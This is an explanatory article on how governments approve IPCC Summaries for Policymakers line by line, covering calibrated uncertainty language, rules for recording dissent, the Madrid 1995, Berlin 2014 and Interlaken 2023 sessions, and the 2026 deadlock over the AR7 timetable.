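# The IPCC's line-by-line approval and the charge that consensus understates disagreement

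## What is the IPCC, and who signs off on what it says?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to give policymakers regular reports on how the climate is changing, the consequences, and how people might limit them or adapt. Scientists write the reports. Government delegates then go through the short summary of each report sentence by sentence, with the authors present, until no delegation still objects. Critics argue that this search for agreement makes the estimates more cautious and hides how much experts disagree. Defenders reply that governments accept the findings because they have agreed to the wording. The dispute has drawn wider interest since governments began to commission international assessments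 of artificial intelligence.

### Members, authors and reports

The IPCC is an organisation of governments. It has 195 members, according to its factsheet (IPCC, 2024). Their representatives form the Panel, which meets in plenary sessions to take the major decisions and elect a Bureau to guide the scientific work. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* (Pielke, 2026) quotes the order, under which withdrawal from a UN body means ceasing to take part in it or fund it, as far as the law permits. A Reuters report that October, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026), still gave 195 member states. Membership is open to every country in the UN or the WMO, so a government that stops attending is presumably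 still counted as a member.

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, which assess research that other scientists have published. The IPCC does no research of its own. Coordinating Lead Authors and Lead Authors are responsible for the chapters, and they bring in Contributing Authors for particular topics. The authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions and removing greenhouse gases from the air. A separate task force develops methods for counting national emissions.

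A full assessment report generally has four parts: a report from each of the three working groups and a Synthesis Report that draws them together. The IPCC numbers its assessments. AR4 appeared in 2007, AR5 in 2013–14 and AR6 in 2021–23, and authors are now drafting AR7. Between assessments, the IPCC publishes Special Reports on single subjects. Each working group report and Special Report consists of the full chapters, which this account calls the underlying report, and a Summary for Policymakers (SPM). Few ministers read the chapters. *Politics of approval*, a study of the IPCC's approval sessions, points out that the SPM's sentences and figures are the ones repeated in speeches, press coverage and the reports of governments and campaign groups, where they shape negotiations.

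### From outline to publication

Governments help shape a report before the writing begins. Experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the Panel then decides whether to prepare the report and settles its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Some governments use this stage to keep subjects out. According to *Governmental approval*, a chapter on how governments take part in the IPCC, delegations have at times opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming. The agreed outline still leaves authors a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

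Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the bureau of each working group picks the authors from those lists and from its own knowledge of the field. Under the rules of procedure, as last amended (IPCC 2013), each author team should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from different regions, a balance of men and women, and both newcomers and experienced authors. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks. A second draft goes to experts and governments together, along with the first draft of the SPM, which the working group's co-chairs are responsible for preparing. The authors then revise the chapters again, and governments send final written comments on the SPM before the session that approves it.

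These rules require Lead Authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", together with the arguments for them. Each chapter also has Review Editors, normally two to four, who check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. They must also ensure that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies, according to a guide for scientists by the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). After publication, the IPCC puts the drafts, comments and authors' replies on its website so that outsiders can trace how a passage changed.

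AR7 is partway through this process. Governments agreed on the outlines of its three working group reports in Hangzhou in February 2025, and the authors were in place by that August. The IPCC (2026) opened Working Group I's first draft to expert review from 10 August to 2 October 2026.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse different parts of a report in different ways, and the IPCC uses three ordinary words for them in a technical sense.

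- Approval applies to the SPM. Delegates discuss the text line by line and agree on every sentence, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. Every member government may attend the working group's session, so once the session has approved an SPM the full Panel can no longer change it. The Panel can only accept it and note any substantial disagreements.
- Adoption applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, a text of 30 to 50 pages. Delegates take it section by section, roughly a page or less at a time. The Synthesis Report also has an SPM of its own, five to ten pages long, which they approve line by line.
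- Acceptance applies to the underlying report. Delegates do not negotiate the chapters. By accepting them, governments declare that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, and the Lead Authors remain responsible for the content.

The cover of a working group's full report must state that the group has accepted it "but not approved in detail". So "the IPCC says" can mean two different things. The governments that took part in the session agreed to each sentence in an SPM, whereas a chapter's sentences have the agreement of its authors, and governments have at most commented on a draft.

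The SPM and the underlying report must also match. According to the IPCC's factsheet on approval, authors take part in the session so that any change to the SPM is consistent with the underlying report and scientifically sound. But after governments have accepted the chapters, authors may still make changes beyond grammar and minor editing where these are needed to bring the chapters into line with the approved SPM, and they must list those changes in writing. The rule alone does not settle whether this lets delegates influence the chapters through the summary, as a critic could argue, or is just housekeeping, as a defender could.

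### Author consensus and government consensus

An SPM depends on two kinds of agreement. Author consensus is agreement on what the evidence shows among the scientists who write a chapter or summary. Government consensus means that no member government sustains an objection when the Panel or a working group adopts a text or makes a decision. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme treats these as different forms of consensus and says researchers have paid little systematic attention to how the IPCC reaches either.

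A minority of governments can block consensus among governments even when no finding about the climate is in dispute. Since 2024 governments have failed at six in-person sessions in a row to agree on when to publish the three AR7 reports, while the authors have gone on drafting them. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa, one group of countries wants all three reports out in time for the second global stocktake, the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends in late 2028. Another group, in which India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal, wants the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. Reasons differ within that group. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reported that Kenya, with China's backing, has asked for more time and money so that scientists from developing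 countries can take part. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four options delegates drew up in Addis Ababa, under which the last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. At a resumed session in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

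If consensus among authors fails, the failure is harder to notice. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it and then become overconfident in it. To counter this, it suggests that each author write down a private judgement of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. It also asks teams to decide early where the chapter should describe a range of views and where it needs one collective finding. A chapter may therefore present several positions and still have the whole team's agreement.

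People who criticise the IPCC for its "consensus" may mean agreement among scientists or agreement among governments. Hulme cites Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, who argued in 2007 that scientists' search for consensus on sea-level rise had drawn attention away from a full exploration of the uncertainty. A separate complaint is that government delegations strike out unwelcome terms. The two problems need different remedies. Removing the delegates would not make a chapter team bolder about ice sheets, and a delegate could still object to "fossil fuel" even if the scientists were polled individually.

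### Calibrated language

Authors state how sure they are in a fixed vocabulary, which the IPCC calls calibrated language. The version in the 2010 guidance note has two scales. One expresses likelihood, and ties each term to a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
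| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap on purpose, so "likely" means a chance of at least about two in three, and possibly much higher. When authors give a "likely" range for a quantity, up to a third of the probability may therefore lie outside it, in the tails of the distribution. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on the tails too, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is very damaging or irreversible.

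The other scale expresses confidence in a finding, in five grades from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose the grade by weighing the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and the degree of agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Agreement mainly means how consistent the scientific literature is. It is not a count of votes by authors or governments. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that confidence is not a probability. Authors should attach a likelihood to a finding only if their confidence in it is high or very high, and in that case they need not state the confidence separately.

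In Working Group I's part of AR6, as Hulme paraphrases it, the authors had "low confidence" on whether, and how fast, the Antarctic ice sheets might contribute substantially to sea-level rise. "Confidence" describes the state of knowledge, not the odds, and "low" is the second-lowest of the five grades. The finding therefore means that the science could not yet support a firm statement. A hurried reader may think it means that a large Antarctic contribution is improbable, but the authors had the word "unlikely" for that, which means a probability of at most 33%. The guidance reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and asks authors to explain carefully why they include them.

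A low confidence grade may mean that the evidence was thin, that the studies contradicted one another, or both. The grade doesn't show which, though the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether experts disagree. Readers have to check the chapter, where authors must give what the guidance calls a traceable account of the evidence and agreement behind the finding. Authors may also apply the scales inconsistently. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of the three special reports that followed AR5, notes criticism that they did so in AR5 and that the distinctions between the framework's terms remained unclear. The IPCC had not revised the framework since 2010, and its 2024 factsheet still refers readers to the same guidance note.

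### Minority reports

Calibrated language combines differing views into a single collective judgement. A minority report presents dissent separately, in a signed statement published with the main report, where members who disagree give their own conclusions and reasons. John Houghton, who co-chaired Working Group I for the first assessment in 1990, acknowledged in the foreword "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate", and called the assessment an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community. A minority report would have published those opinions with the names of the people who held them.

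Hulme writes that IPCC procedures allow formal "minority reports" on an SPM, though governments and authors rarely use them. The written procedures provide for less than that. When the Panel accepts a report, it must note any substantial disagreements, but the note need not include alternative conclusions or be signed. Technical Papers, a minor class of document based on earlier reports, can include a footnote with differing views if the IPCC's Bureau thinks one is necessary, but those views come from the final review by governments, not from dissenting authors.

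## What happens in an approval session, and can a dissent be recorded?

The IPCC (2010) listed governments' "word-by-word, consensus approval" of the SPM as one of four safeguards of its integrity, along with balanced author teams, full coverage of the literature and two rounds of review. Few outsiders see how this approval works, because sessions are closed so that participants can speak freely. When social scientists asked to record one in 2013, nobody had ever done so, according to The Scientist's *Inside the IPCC*. The public learns about the sessions from participants' memoirs, from a few scholars who sat in, and from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that names the countries speaking in plenary but not in the smaller groups. *The Politics of Approval* draws on all of these sources, and on interviews, to describe in detail how a session runs.

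### From the screen to the gavel

A session normally lasts about five days, but the AR6 sessions took place online and lasted two weeks each. Delegations sit in alphabetical order, with observer organisations and most of the authors behind them. They face a podium where the working group's co-chairs sit with support staff and the authors responsible for the passage under discussion. In the weeks before, the authors have revised the SPM in response to governments' written comments. Delegates often receive the new version only a day, and sometimes an hour, before the session opens. Co-chairs choose when to release it, because an early release gives governments time to prepare firm positions, while a late one means that the session starts with complaints.

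The text appears on a screen with the first passage highlighted in yellow. The authors responsible for it explain what they have changed and which parts of the chapters support it. Delegates then raise their country flags to speak. Most ask what a term means or request a clearer one, and the chair presses them to be brief and to propose specific wording. The authors say whether each proposal fits or distorts the chapter and the literature behind it. Once nobody objects, the chair brings down the gavel and the session moves to the next passage.

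If the plenary cannot agree on a passage, the chair sends it to a smaller group. A contact group has a scheduled time and two chairs, normally one from a developed and one from a developing country. In a huddle, which is less formal, a bureau member gathers the authors and the delegates concerned at the side of the hall or in the corridor. Authors may step outside to redraft among themselves or call colleagues from the chapter team. Delegates may send a photograph of the new wording to their capital or telephone a minister. This can take minutes or days, and the result has to go back to the plenary, where any delegation may object again.

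Approval sessions are short of time. Discussion of the opening paragraphs sometimes lasts until the end of the second day, and most sessions end with a sleepless night of talks that continue in English after the interpreters have gone home. Experienced chairs go slowly at first to earn the delegates' trust and rely on the shared sense of urgency later. This approach went wrong in 2007 for Working Group II, whose session overran by a day and which some participants called one of the worst meetings they had ever attended. At a session in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) agreed that chairs should set up contact groups promptly, but it treated this as good chairing practice and did not change the rules.

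Delegations differ widely in size and in how often they speak. According to attendance lists in *The Politics of Approval*, an average of 111 governments took part in approving each Synthesis Report, and 104 of the 177 countries that came to at least one of those sessions typically sent a single delegate. One person cannot follow the plenary and a contact group at once, or stay alert through the night. In the three working group sessions of AR6, the EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Government consensus on a sentence therefore means that nobody in the room objected when the gavel fell. Some of the governments that stayed silent had argued over every word, and others may have had no delegate free to follow the discussion.

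### What authors can refuse and what governments can delete

The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) provide that the Coordinating Lead Authors "should be consulted" to ensure that the SPM is fully consistent with the underlying report, but they do not give authors a vote. In practice, delegates treat the authors as the judges of consistency, and a proposal is hard to pass if the authors reject it as contrary to the chapters.

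But consistency limits only what an SPM states. A summary that omits a finding is still consistent with the chapters, so authors cannot use consistency to insist that a sentence stay in. Governments can also ask for a qualifier that the literature permits, or for vaguer wording that the authors cannot call false.

In 2007, the authors' wording survived government objections in one session but not in another. China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken Working Group I's finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for example by striking out "very", but the published SPM kept it. In Working Group II, delegates lowered the stated certainty of a finding after the same two countries objected. Newspapers reported that a lead author had walked out, though accounts of the episode differ. During the approval of Working Group III's SPM for AR6, Saudi Arabia intervened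 at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word narrows a statement about fossil fuels to those burned without technology such as carbon capture.

The most extensive deletions came in Berlin in 2014, when Working Group III's SPM for AR5 was up for approval. The draft grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing. Developed countries favoured the new grouping. Several developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep the division in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, under which developed countries took the lead in cutting emissions. They feared that negotiators would use the SPM in the talks then under way on a new climate agreement. A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, and the plenary removed four figures, all the related paragraphs and the references to the relevant material in the underlying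 report.

The authors could not stop the deletions, so they protested elsewhere. Some published the deleted figures in the journal *Science* with an account of what had happened. Robert Stavins, who had drafted a passage on international cooperation that delegates also cut, wrote to the bureau and later posted his letter and the deleted text on his blog. Readers could therefore find the material, but no government had endorsed it. According to *The Politics of Approval*, most interventions have much smaller effects. They replace words or reorder sentences, and sometimes make them clearer.

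### One sentence in Madrid, 1995

The best-known negotiation over a single finding took place in Madrid in 1995, when Working Group I met to approve its SPM for the second assessment. The first assessment, in 1990, had stated with certainty that human activities were increasing atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases. The second assessment had to state whether the effect on the climate was already visible.

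Saudi Arabia objected repeatedly. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led its delegation and was its chief climate negotiator, exchanged notes during the session with Don Pearlman, a lobbyist for fossil fuel interests. In 1990 such observers had been free to propose wording, but in Madrid the co-chair asked them to leave the speaking to governments. Delegates and authors met in a small group to find wording that everyone could accept. The Saudi delegation stayed away, then objected in the plenary to what the group had agreed.

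Ben Santer, the lead author, lost his temper and said the Saudis could have raised their points in the group if they had come. Al Sabban answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". By then no other country supported him. The only option left was a footnote naming Saudi Arabia as the only government that disagreed, and the delegation withdrew its objection rather than accept one.

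According to participants' later accounts, the delegates considered several adjectives for the human influence, including the stronger "appreciable", before settling on "discernible". Skea (2025), in *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk he gave as chair of the IPCC, compares this wording with that of other assessments. In 1995 the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", while in AR6 it is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The Madrid sentence is hedged with "balance of evidence", "suggests" and "discernible". It still committed every government in the room to the view that the human effect had become visible, which the Saudi delegation had resisted throughout the session.

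### The rule for when consensus fails

The threat of a footnote was real because the IPCC's rules allow one. The session on the 1990 synthesis had run a day over and finished at four in the morning, with most delegates crowded at the front of the hall, shouting at each other, and some developing countries refusing to join a consensus document. The following year the Panel wrote down what should happen when agreement fails.

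The provision is now Principle 10 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work, which the IPCC (2013) last amended at a session in Batumi. It obliges the Panel and its working groups to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If the body concerned judges consensus impossible, the next step depends on what it is deciding:

- When governments approve, adopt or accept a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differences over science, technology or economics go into the document itself, as appropriate. Differences over policy or procedure go into the report of the session, which is the official record of the meeting.
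- Procedural decisions fall under the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which include rules for voting.

Governments can therefore have their dissent recorded, contrary to the common claim that dissent has no place in the IPCC. The rule also implies that no single government has an absolute veto over a sentence, since the others could judge consensus impossible, keep the sentence and record the objection.

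In Berlin the delegates deleted the disputed passages instead. This may be partly because large countries were on both sides, while a footnote suits an isolated objector, as in Madrid. Dropping a paragraph is also easier under time pressure than printing it with a list of governments that reject it.

Individual authors have no such right, because Principle 10 applies to the Panel and its working groups, whose members are governments. But according to Skea, authors must record in the report any views that are scientifically or technically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus. The author team writes that passage and need not name the scientists who hold the view.

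### How governments have used it

Skea's examples of recorded dissent all come from governments. Two are footnotes in Working Group III's 2007 SPM. One is attached to a statement that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 at carbon prices of up to 50 dollars per tonne, up from 16% in 2005, although safety, weapons proliferation and waste remained constraints. The footnote reads, "Austria could not agree with this statement." Austria gave no reason or alternative figure.

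Tuvalu's footnote is closer to a scientific argument. Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of using forests to limit climate change, and quoted the underlying report's statement that those costs rise significantly when you include what the land could have earned from other uses. Readers can check this in the chapter and decide whether the SPM simplified too much.

Saudi Arabia and the United States entered longer reservations on the 2018 Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C. The Saudi delegation made its statement a condition of accepting the report. It objected that the report discussed national climate pledges, which in its view the Panel had agreed to leave out when it settled the outline. It attached a list of the sections it wanted removed.

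The United States argued, more broadly, that governments do not negotiate the chapters and that by approving the SPM they confirm only that it is consistent with those chapters. On this view, neither the chapters nor the approval of the SPM showed that the United States endorsed the findings. This reading of the rules is defensible, and it counts against the argument that line-by-line approval binds governments to the science. The United States also complained that authors had substantially revised parts of the report after the last full review. Both reservations mainly concern mandate and procedure, so under Principle 10 they belong in the report of the session, where few readers of an SPM would look.

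Delegates have also put disputes into footnotes. Skea gives four examples from AR6 under the heading "Beam me out of here". One defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without substantial cuts in their emissions, such as capturing 90% or more of a power plant's carbon dioxide. Another explains that scientists use the term "nature-based solutions" widely but not universally, and that some worry it will mislead people into thinking that nature alone can solve the problem. Such footnotes give readers useful information about a disagreement but do not identify which delegations were on which side.

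Even a signed footnote is very different from a minority report by scientists, because it usually records only that a government objects to a sentence. Readers can't easily tell whether the government objects because it doubts the science or because the sentence would hurt it in negotiations. An author who disagrees with the rest of the team can try to have the view described in the chapter, publish it elsewhere, or resign. Some critics have proposed letting dissenting authors publish a signed statement alongside the report, but authors have no right to do so.

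### The AR7 timetable

Governments find it harder to proceed without consensus when they are deciding on the IPCC's own work, because a footnote can record a dissent over a sentence but can't settle a report's publication date. The Panel has been trying to agree on the AR7 schedule since early 2024. By May 2025, according to Skea, it had also failed to agree on the outline of a methodology report on removing and capturing carbon dioxide. Nor had it agreed on the report of its 61st session, the kind of document where Principle 10 calls for disagreements over procedure to be recorded.

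When the Panel met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, the co-chairs' two earlier proposals had produced only deadlock. A contact group under Brazil and Ireland drew up seven options and reduced them to four, which Bomzan lists:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
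| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under options 1 and 4, all three reports would be out before the second global stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028. Under option 2, two would be out by then, and under option 3, only the first. The stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, and under every option only Working Group I's report would be ready by then.

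European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American governments want the reports in time for the stocktake. They argue mainly that an assessment cannot inform decisions that governments have already taken. The least developed countries add that the reports at risk of delay are the ones on impacts, adaptation, finance and loss and damage, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). After the Addis Ababa session, nearly 120 of the 664 AR7 authors made the same argument about timing in an open letter and promised to continue their work, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

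At the meeting in Addis Ababa, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029. The authors have been in place only since August 2025, so the faster options would leave little more than three years for the whole assessment. These countries argue that a faster schedule would overload authors, reviewers and governments, and leave too little time for research from poorer countries to be published and assessed. They also say that timing the reports to fit the stocktake would politicise the science and compromise the IPCC's independence.

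Others suspect a different motive. dpa's *Klimawandel* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China as large producers of oil, gas or coal that have tried to delay the reports because they reject calls for tougher climate measures. Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who has taken part in the IPCC for over three decades, accuses several governments of using the consensus rule to slow progress. But a country's exports do not prove its motives, and the worry about participation extends beyond oil producers to Kenya. Zambia argued that the IPCC could protect developing countries' participation and still meet the 2028 deadline by keeping review periods from overlapping and offering more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

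Delegates also discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat estimated could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter. The Panel didn't approve the idea, because it agreed on neither the timetable nor the budget. The talks ran past their scheduled end, and some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave for their flights before Skea suspended the session. Varadhan warned that, because of the impasse, governments might have to make their next climate decisions without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed.

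The dispute continued at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November. In early December, governments meeting online reached a budget deal that allows the work to continue, but they can't settle the timetable until their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea said he was encouraged by the constructive tone, Europa Press reported. In Singapore, governments will also consider the Special Report on climate change and cities, the first report of the AR7 cycle.

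If a publication date is a procedural issue, as it appears to be, Principle 10 might let the Panel declare consensus impossible and vote on the date under the WMO's regulations. So far the Panel has kept looking for agreement. A vote would settle the date, but the losing governments would later have to approve the SPMs line by line, and they could make those sessions very long.

The Principles are due for review at least every five years. The Panel postponed that review in Bangkok in March 2026, at the fifth of the six sessions that failed to produce a timetable. Governments would first have to seek consensus on any change to Principle 10.

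## Do governments change what the scientists concluded, and what does their approval buy?

Governments often change which findings an SPM includes and the strength of their wording. There is much less evidence that governments overturn conclusions. The most direct check is to compare the draft authors send to governments with the text governments approve.

### What changes between draft and approved text

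Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, made this comparison for the eight SPMs of AR4 and AR5. They counted the words, figures and tables in each version. For Working Group II's SPM in AR5, they also had the intermediate version, a revised draft that the authors brought to the session. They listed every change to that SPM and assigned each one up to two purposes from eleven categories, such as clarity, scientific rigour and policy relevance.

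All eight SPMs grew. The average AR5 summary went from about 8,300 words to 10,500, not counting the words in figures and tables.

| Summary | Growth in words | Words deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| AR4, Working Group I | 25% | 7 |
| AR4, Working Group II | 17% | 47 |
| AR4, Working Group III | 53% | 11 |
| AR4, Synthesis Report | 31% | 17 |
| AR5, Working Group I | 20% | 13 |
| AR5, Working Group II | 25% | 12 |
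| AR5, Working Group III | 27% | 33 |
| AR5, Synthesis Report | 35% | 9 |

The two SPMs with the heaviest deletions came from the fraught Working Group II session of 2007 and the Berlin session of 2014. Mach and colleagues suggest that political tension may have caused the cuts. But the IPCC authors may also have rewritten these two drafts so heavily beforehand that delegates had trouble following the changes, which would have made the sessions more tense.

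A longer summary doesn't necessarily keep the findings intact, because a caveat such as "unabated" also adds words. The word counts also leave out figures, so the table shows Working Group III's AR5 summary as 27% longer even though it lost several figures in Berlin.

The detailed coding of Working Group II's summary gives more evidence of what governments want. It covers 886 changes, of which the authors made 598 before the session and 288 came during it. Before the session, the most common purposes were clarity (20%) and scientific rigour (18%). During it, the most common were policy relevance and more comprehensive examples, at 15% each, and another 17% of purposes concerned emphasis and balance. Changes to how heavily a statement was qualified made up only 6%, about the same as before the session. That share would probably be larger if delegates had come mainly to hedge the findings.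 But the category doesn't show whether a qualification was added or removed, and some hedging may have been coded as "balance". Governments also influenced the authors' 598 changes, which were made in response to government comments.

Mach and colleagues also tracked passages that they considered politically sensitive, and most of these got longer. In Working Group I's AR5 summary, the text on observed warming grew by 64%, and the text on the so-called hiatus, an apparent slowdown in surface warming that had been in the news before the session, more than doubled. Working Group II's findings on global economic losses grew by 129%. But Working Group III's section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and a box in the Synthesis Report on the UN climate convention's central goal, avoiding dangerous interference with the climate, was removed. A box on the same subject had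 come out of Working Group II's own session a third longer. Sensitive passages can therefore survive approval, and Mach and colleagues think that a good deal depends on how the chairs run the session.

They conclude that approval generally adds explanation and relevance, but concede that extensive cuts may distort a summary's content. They were studying their own work. The citation for the IPCC's *Summary for policymakers* (2014) lists Field, Mach and Mastrandrea as editors, and Field co-chaired the working group. He told Inside Climate News, for *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval process was "a little jewel". Because they were involved, they knew why each change had been made, which an outsider could only guess. But they were also assessing a session they had helped to run, and it had relatively few deletions.

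Field also gave the best-known description of the limits on governments, telling the Associated Press in *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists have a two-way valve and can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only move them out. He thought this helped explain why IPCC findings always feel "so measured and carefully couched". The comparison shows who has the final say, but it omits how often governments ask for additions and the authors agree to supply them from the chapters.

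### Berlin, 2014: grouping countries by income

Delegates removed the World Bank's four income groups, which run from low to high, from the Berlin draft. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the authors gave scientific reasons for using these groups. They said that researchers use income widely, that it was the strongest determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that having four groups kept the countries within each group similar and the groups distinct from one another.

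Besides worrying about the coming climate negotiations, opponents had technical objections. They said that grouping countries by income at a single moment biased the results, and that income did not "capture history", meaning the emissions of countries that had industrialised early. They proposed using other indicators, the climate convention's division between developed and developing countries, or the five regions the authors had used in the underlying report. The authors replied that any of these would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

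Two compromises failed. Some countries proposed a footnote explaining that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others thought this was not enough. On the last day of talks, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything but a note on method, while keeping roughly the same four groups. Several countries rejected that too. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, then told the plenary that there was no agreement, and delegates decided to delete the disputed material.

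The deleted figures showed carbon dioxide emissions by region, total emissions by income group, how those totals had changed, and how emissions differ when counted where goods are consumed rather than where they are made. Two paragraphs and part of a third were also deleted. One country asked that the SPM at least point readers to the relevant figures and chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those opposed, and the plenary removed the two references to chapter sections that used the income groups. A German proposal to state that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010 also failed.

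Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, explains why the material was awkward for both sides. The material showed that industrialised countries had contributed most to warming since the industrial revolution, but that their emissions had begun to level off in the previous decade while those of upper-middle-income countries had risen fast.

That July, three groups of IPCC authors commented on the episode in *Science*. David Victor and colleagues argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust after years of work and review. They considered the missing data essential because no agreement could stabilise the climate without the countries whose emissions were soaring. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation* (2014), wanted the IPCC to engage with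 the political implications of its findings rather than try to insulate itself from them. According to Pidcock, they thought approval was worth preserving because it distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical reports. Edenhofer and Jan Minx maintained that the summary remained scientifically credible and that the authors' involvement had kept it consistent with the underlying report.

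Edenhofer and Minx were defending the text that remained, while Victor and colleagues were objecting to the deletions. Both can be right, because the approved SPM could be accurate throughout and still not show negotiators which groups of countries were driving the growth in emissions.

Dubash and colleagues also had a point, because the data alone don't determine how to group countries. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) later argued that if an assessment takes sides on a disputed question of values, people who disagree with its position are likely to reject the whole assessment. That is a reason to be careful about which grouping to put in a summary, but a weaker reason to remove the references that would have let readers find the data in the chapters.

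Most of the other disputed findings in Berlin survived in some form. The draft stated that burning fossil fuels accounted for 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia, with support from Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar, Iraq and others, wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels. The final text gives about 78% for 1970 to 2010, with a similar share for 2000 to 2010, and it keeps "fossil fuel combustion" while adding industrial processes. It also keeps the figure of 40–70% for the emission cuts needed by 2050 in scenarios that would probably keep warming below 2°C, despite objections from several developing countries. But China got delegates to drop the draft's warning that higher temperatures "cannot be excluded due to climate response uncertainties", though they kept a temperature range and restored the median values.

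### Interlaken, 2023: who changed which sentence

In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the SPM of AR6's Synthesis Report. Much of the draft came, often word for word, from reports that governments had already endorsed, so delegates mainly decided what to select and emphasise. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) names the countries behind most of the changes made in plenary. The table sorts some of the more telling changes by their effect.

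| Effect | What happened to the text | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified | A figure's label changed from "water scarcity" to "physical water availability" | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Canada and the United States found the old label confusing |
| Clarified | The share of historical carbon dioxide emissions from before 1990 (58%) joined the share since then (42%) | India asked, with Saudi Arabia, China, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico |
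| Strengthened | "Strong" cuts in emissions became "deep, rapid, and sustained" in a headline statement | Switzerland asked |
| Strengthened | A best estimate of 3.2°C joined the range of 2.2–3.5°C for warming under current policies | The European Union asked |
| Weakened | "Without additional abatement" now qualified a statement on emissions from fossil fuel infrastructure | Saudi Arabia asked |
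| Weakened | A vaguer sentence took the place of a proposed one on cheap solar and wind power | Denmark, Norway and Germany proposed the original; Saudi Arabia opposed it |
| Deleted | A headline statement lost its reference to the carbon budget for 2°C | Luxembourg, Germany and China questioned the deletion |
| Kept out | A new figure tracing the chain from emissions to warming did not go in | France proposed it; Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it |

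How to label a change is open to argument. The sentence on infrastructure compared the carbon dioxide that existing and planned power plants and other facilities would emit with the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given level. Saudi Arabia's qualifier clarified the sentence in that it spelled out an assumption behind the calculation, since operators could fit equipment that captures some of the carbon. But it also drew attention to carbon capture as a way to keep the plants running, and Germany objected that it seemed to prescribe policy. When delegates asked why the comparison with the 2°C budget had gone, the authors replied that it would need a separate statement. A later paragraph in the draft still made the comparison, and delegates approved a revised version of that paragraph after a contact group met.

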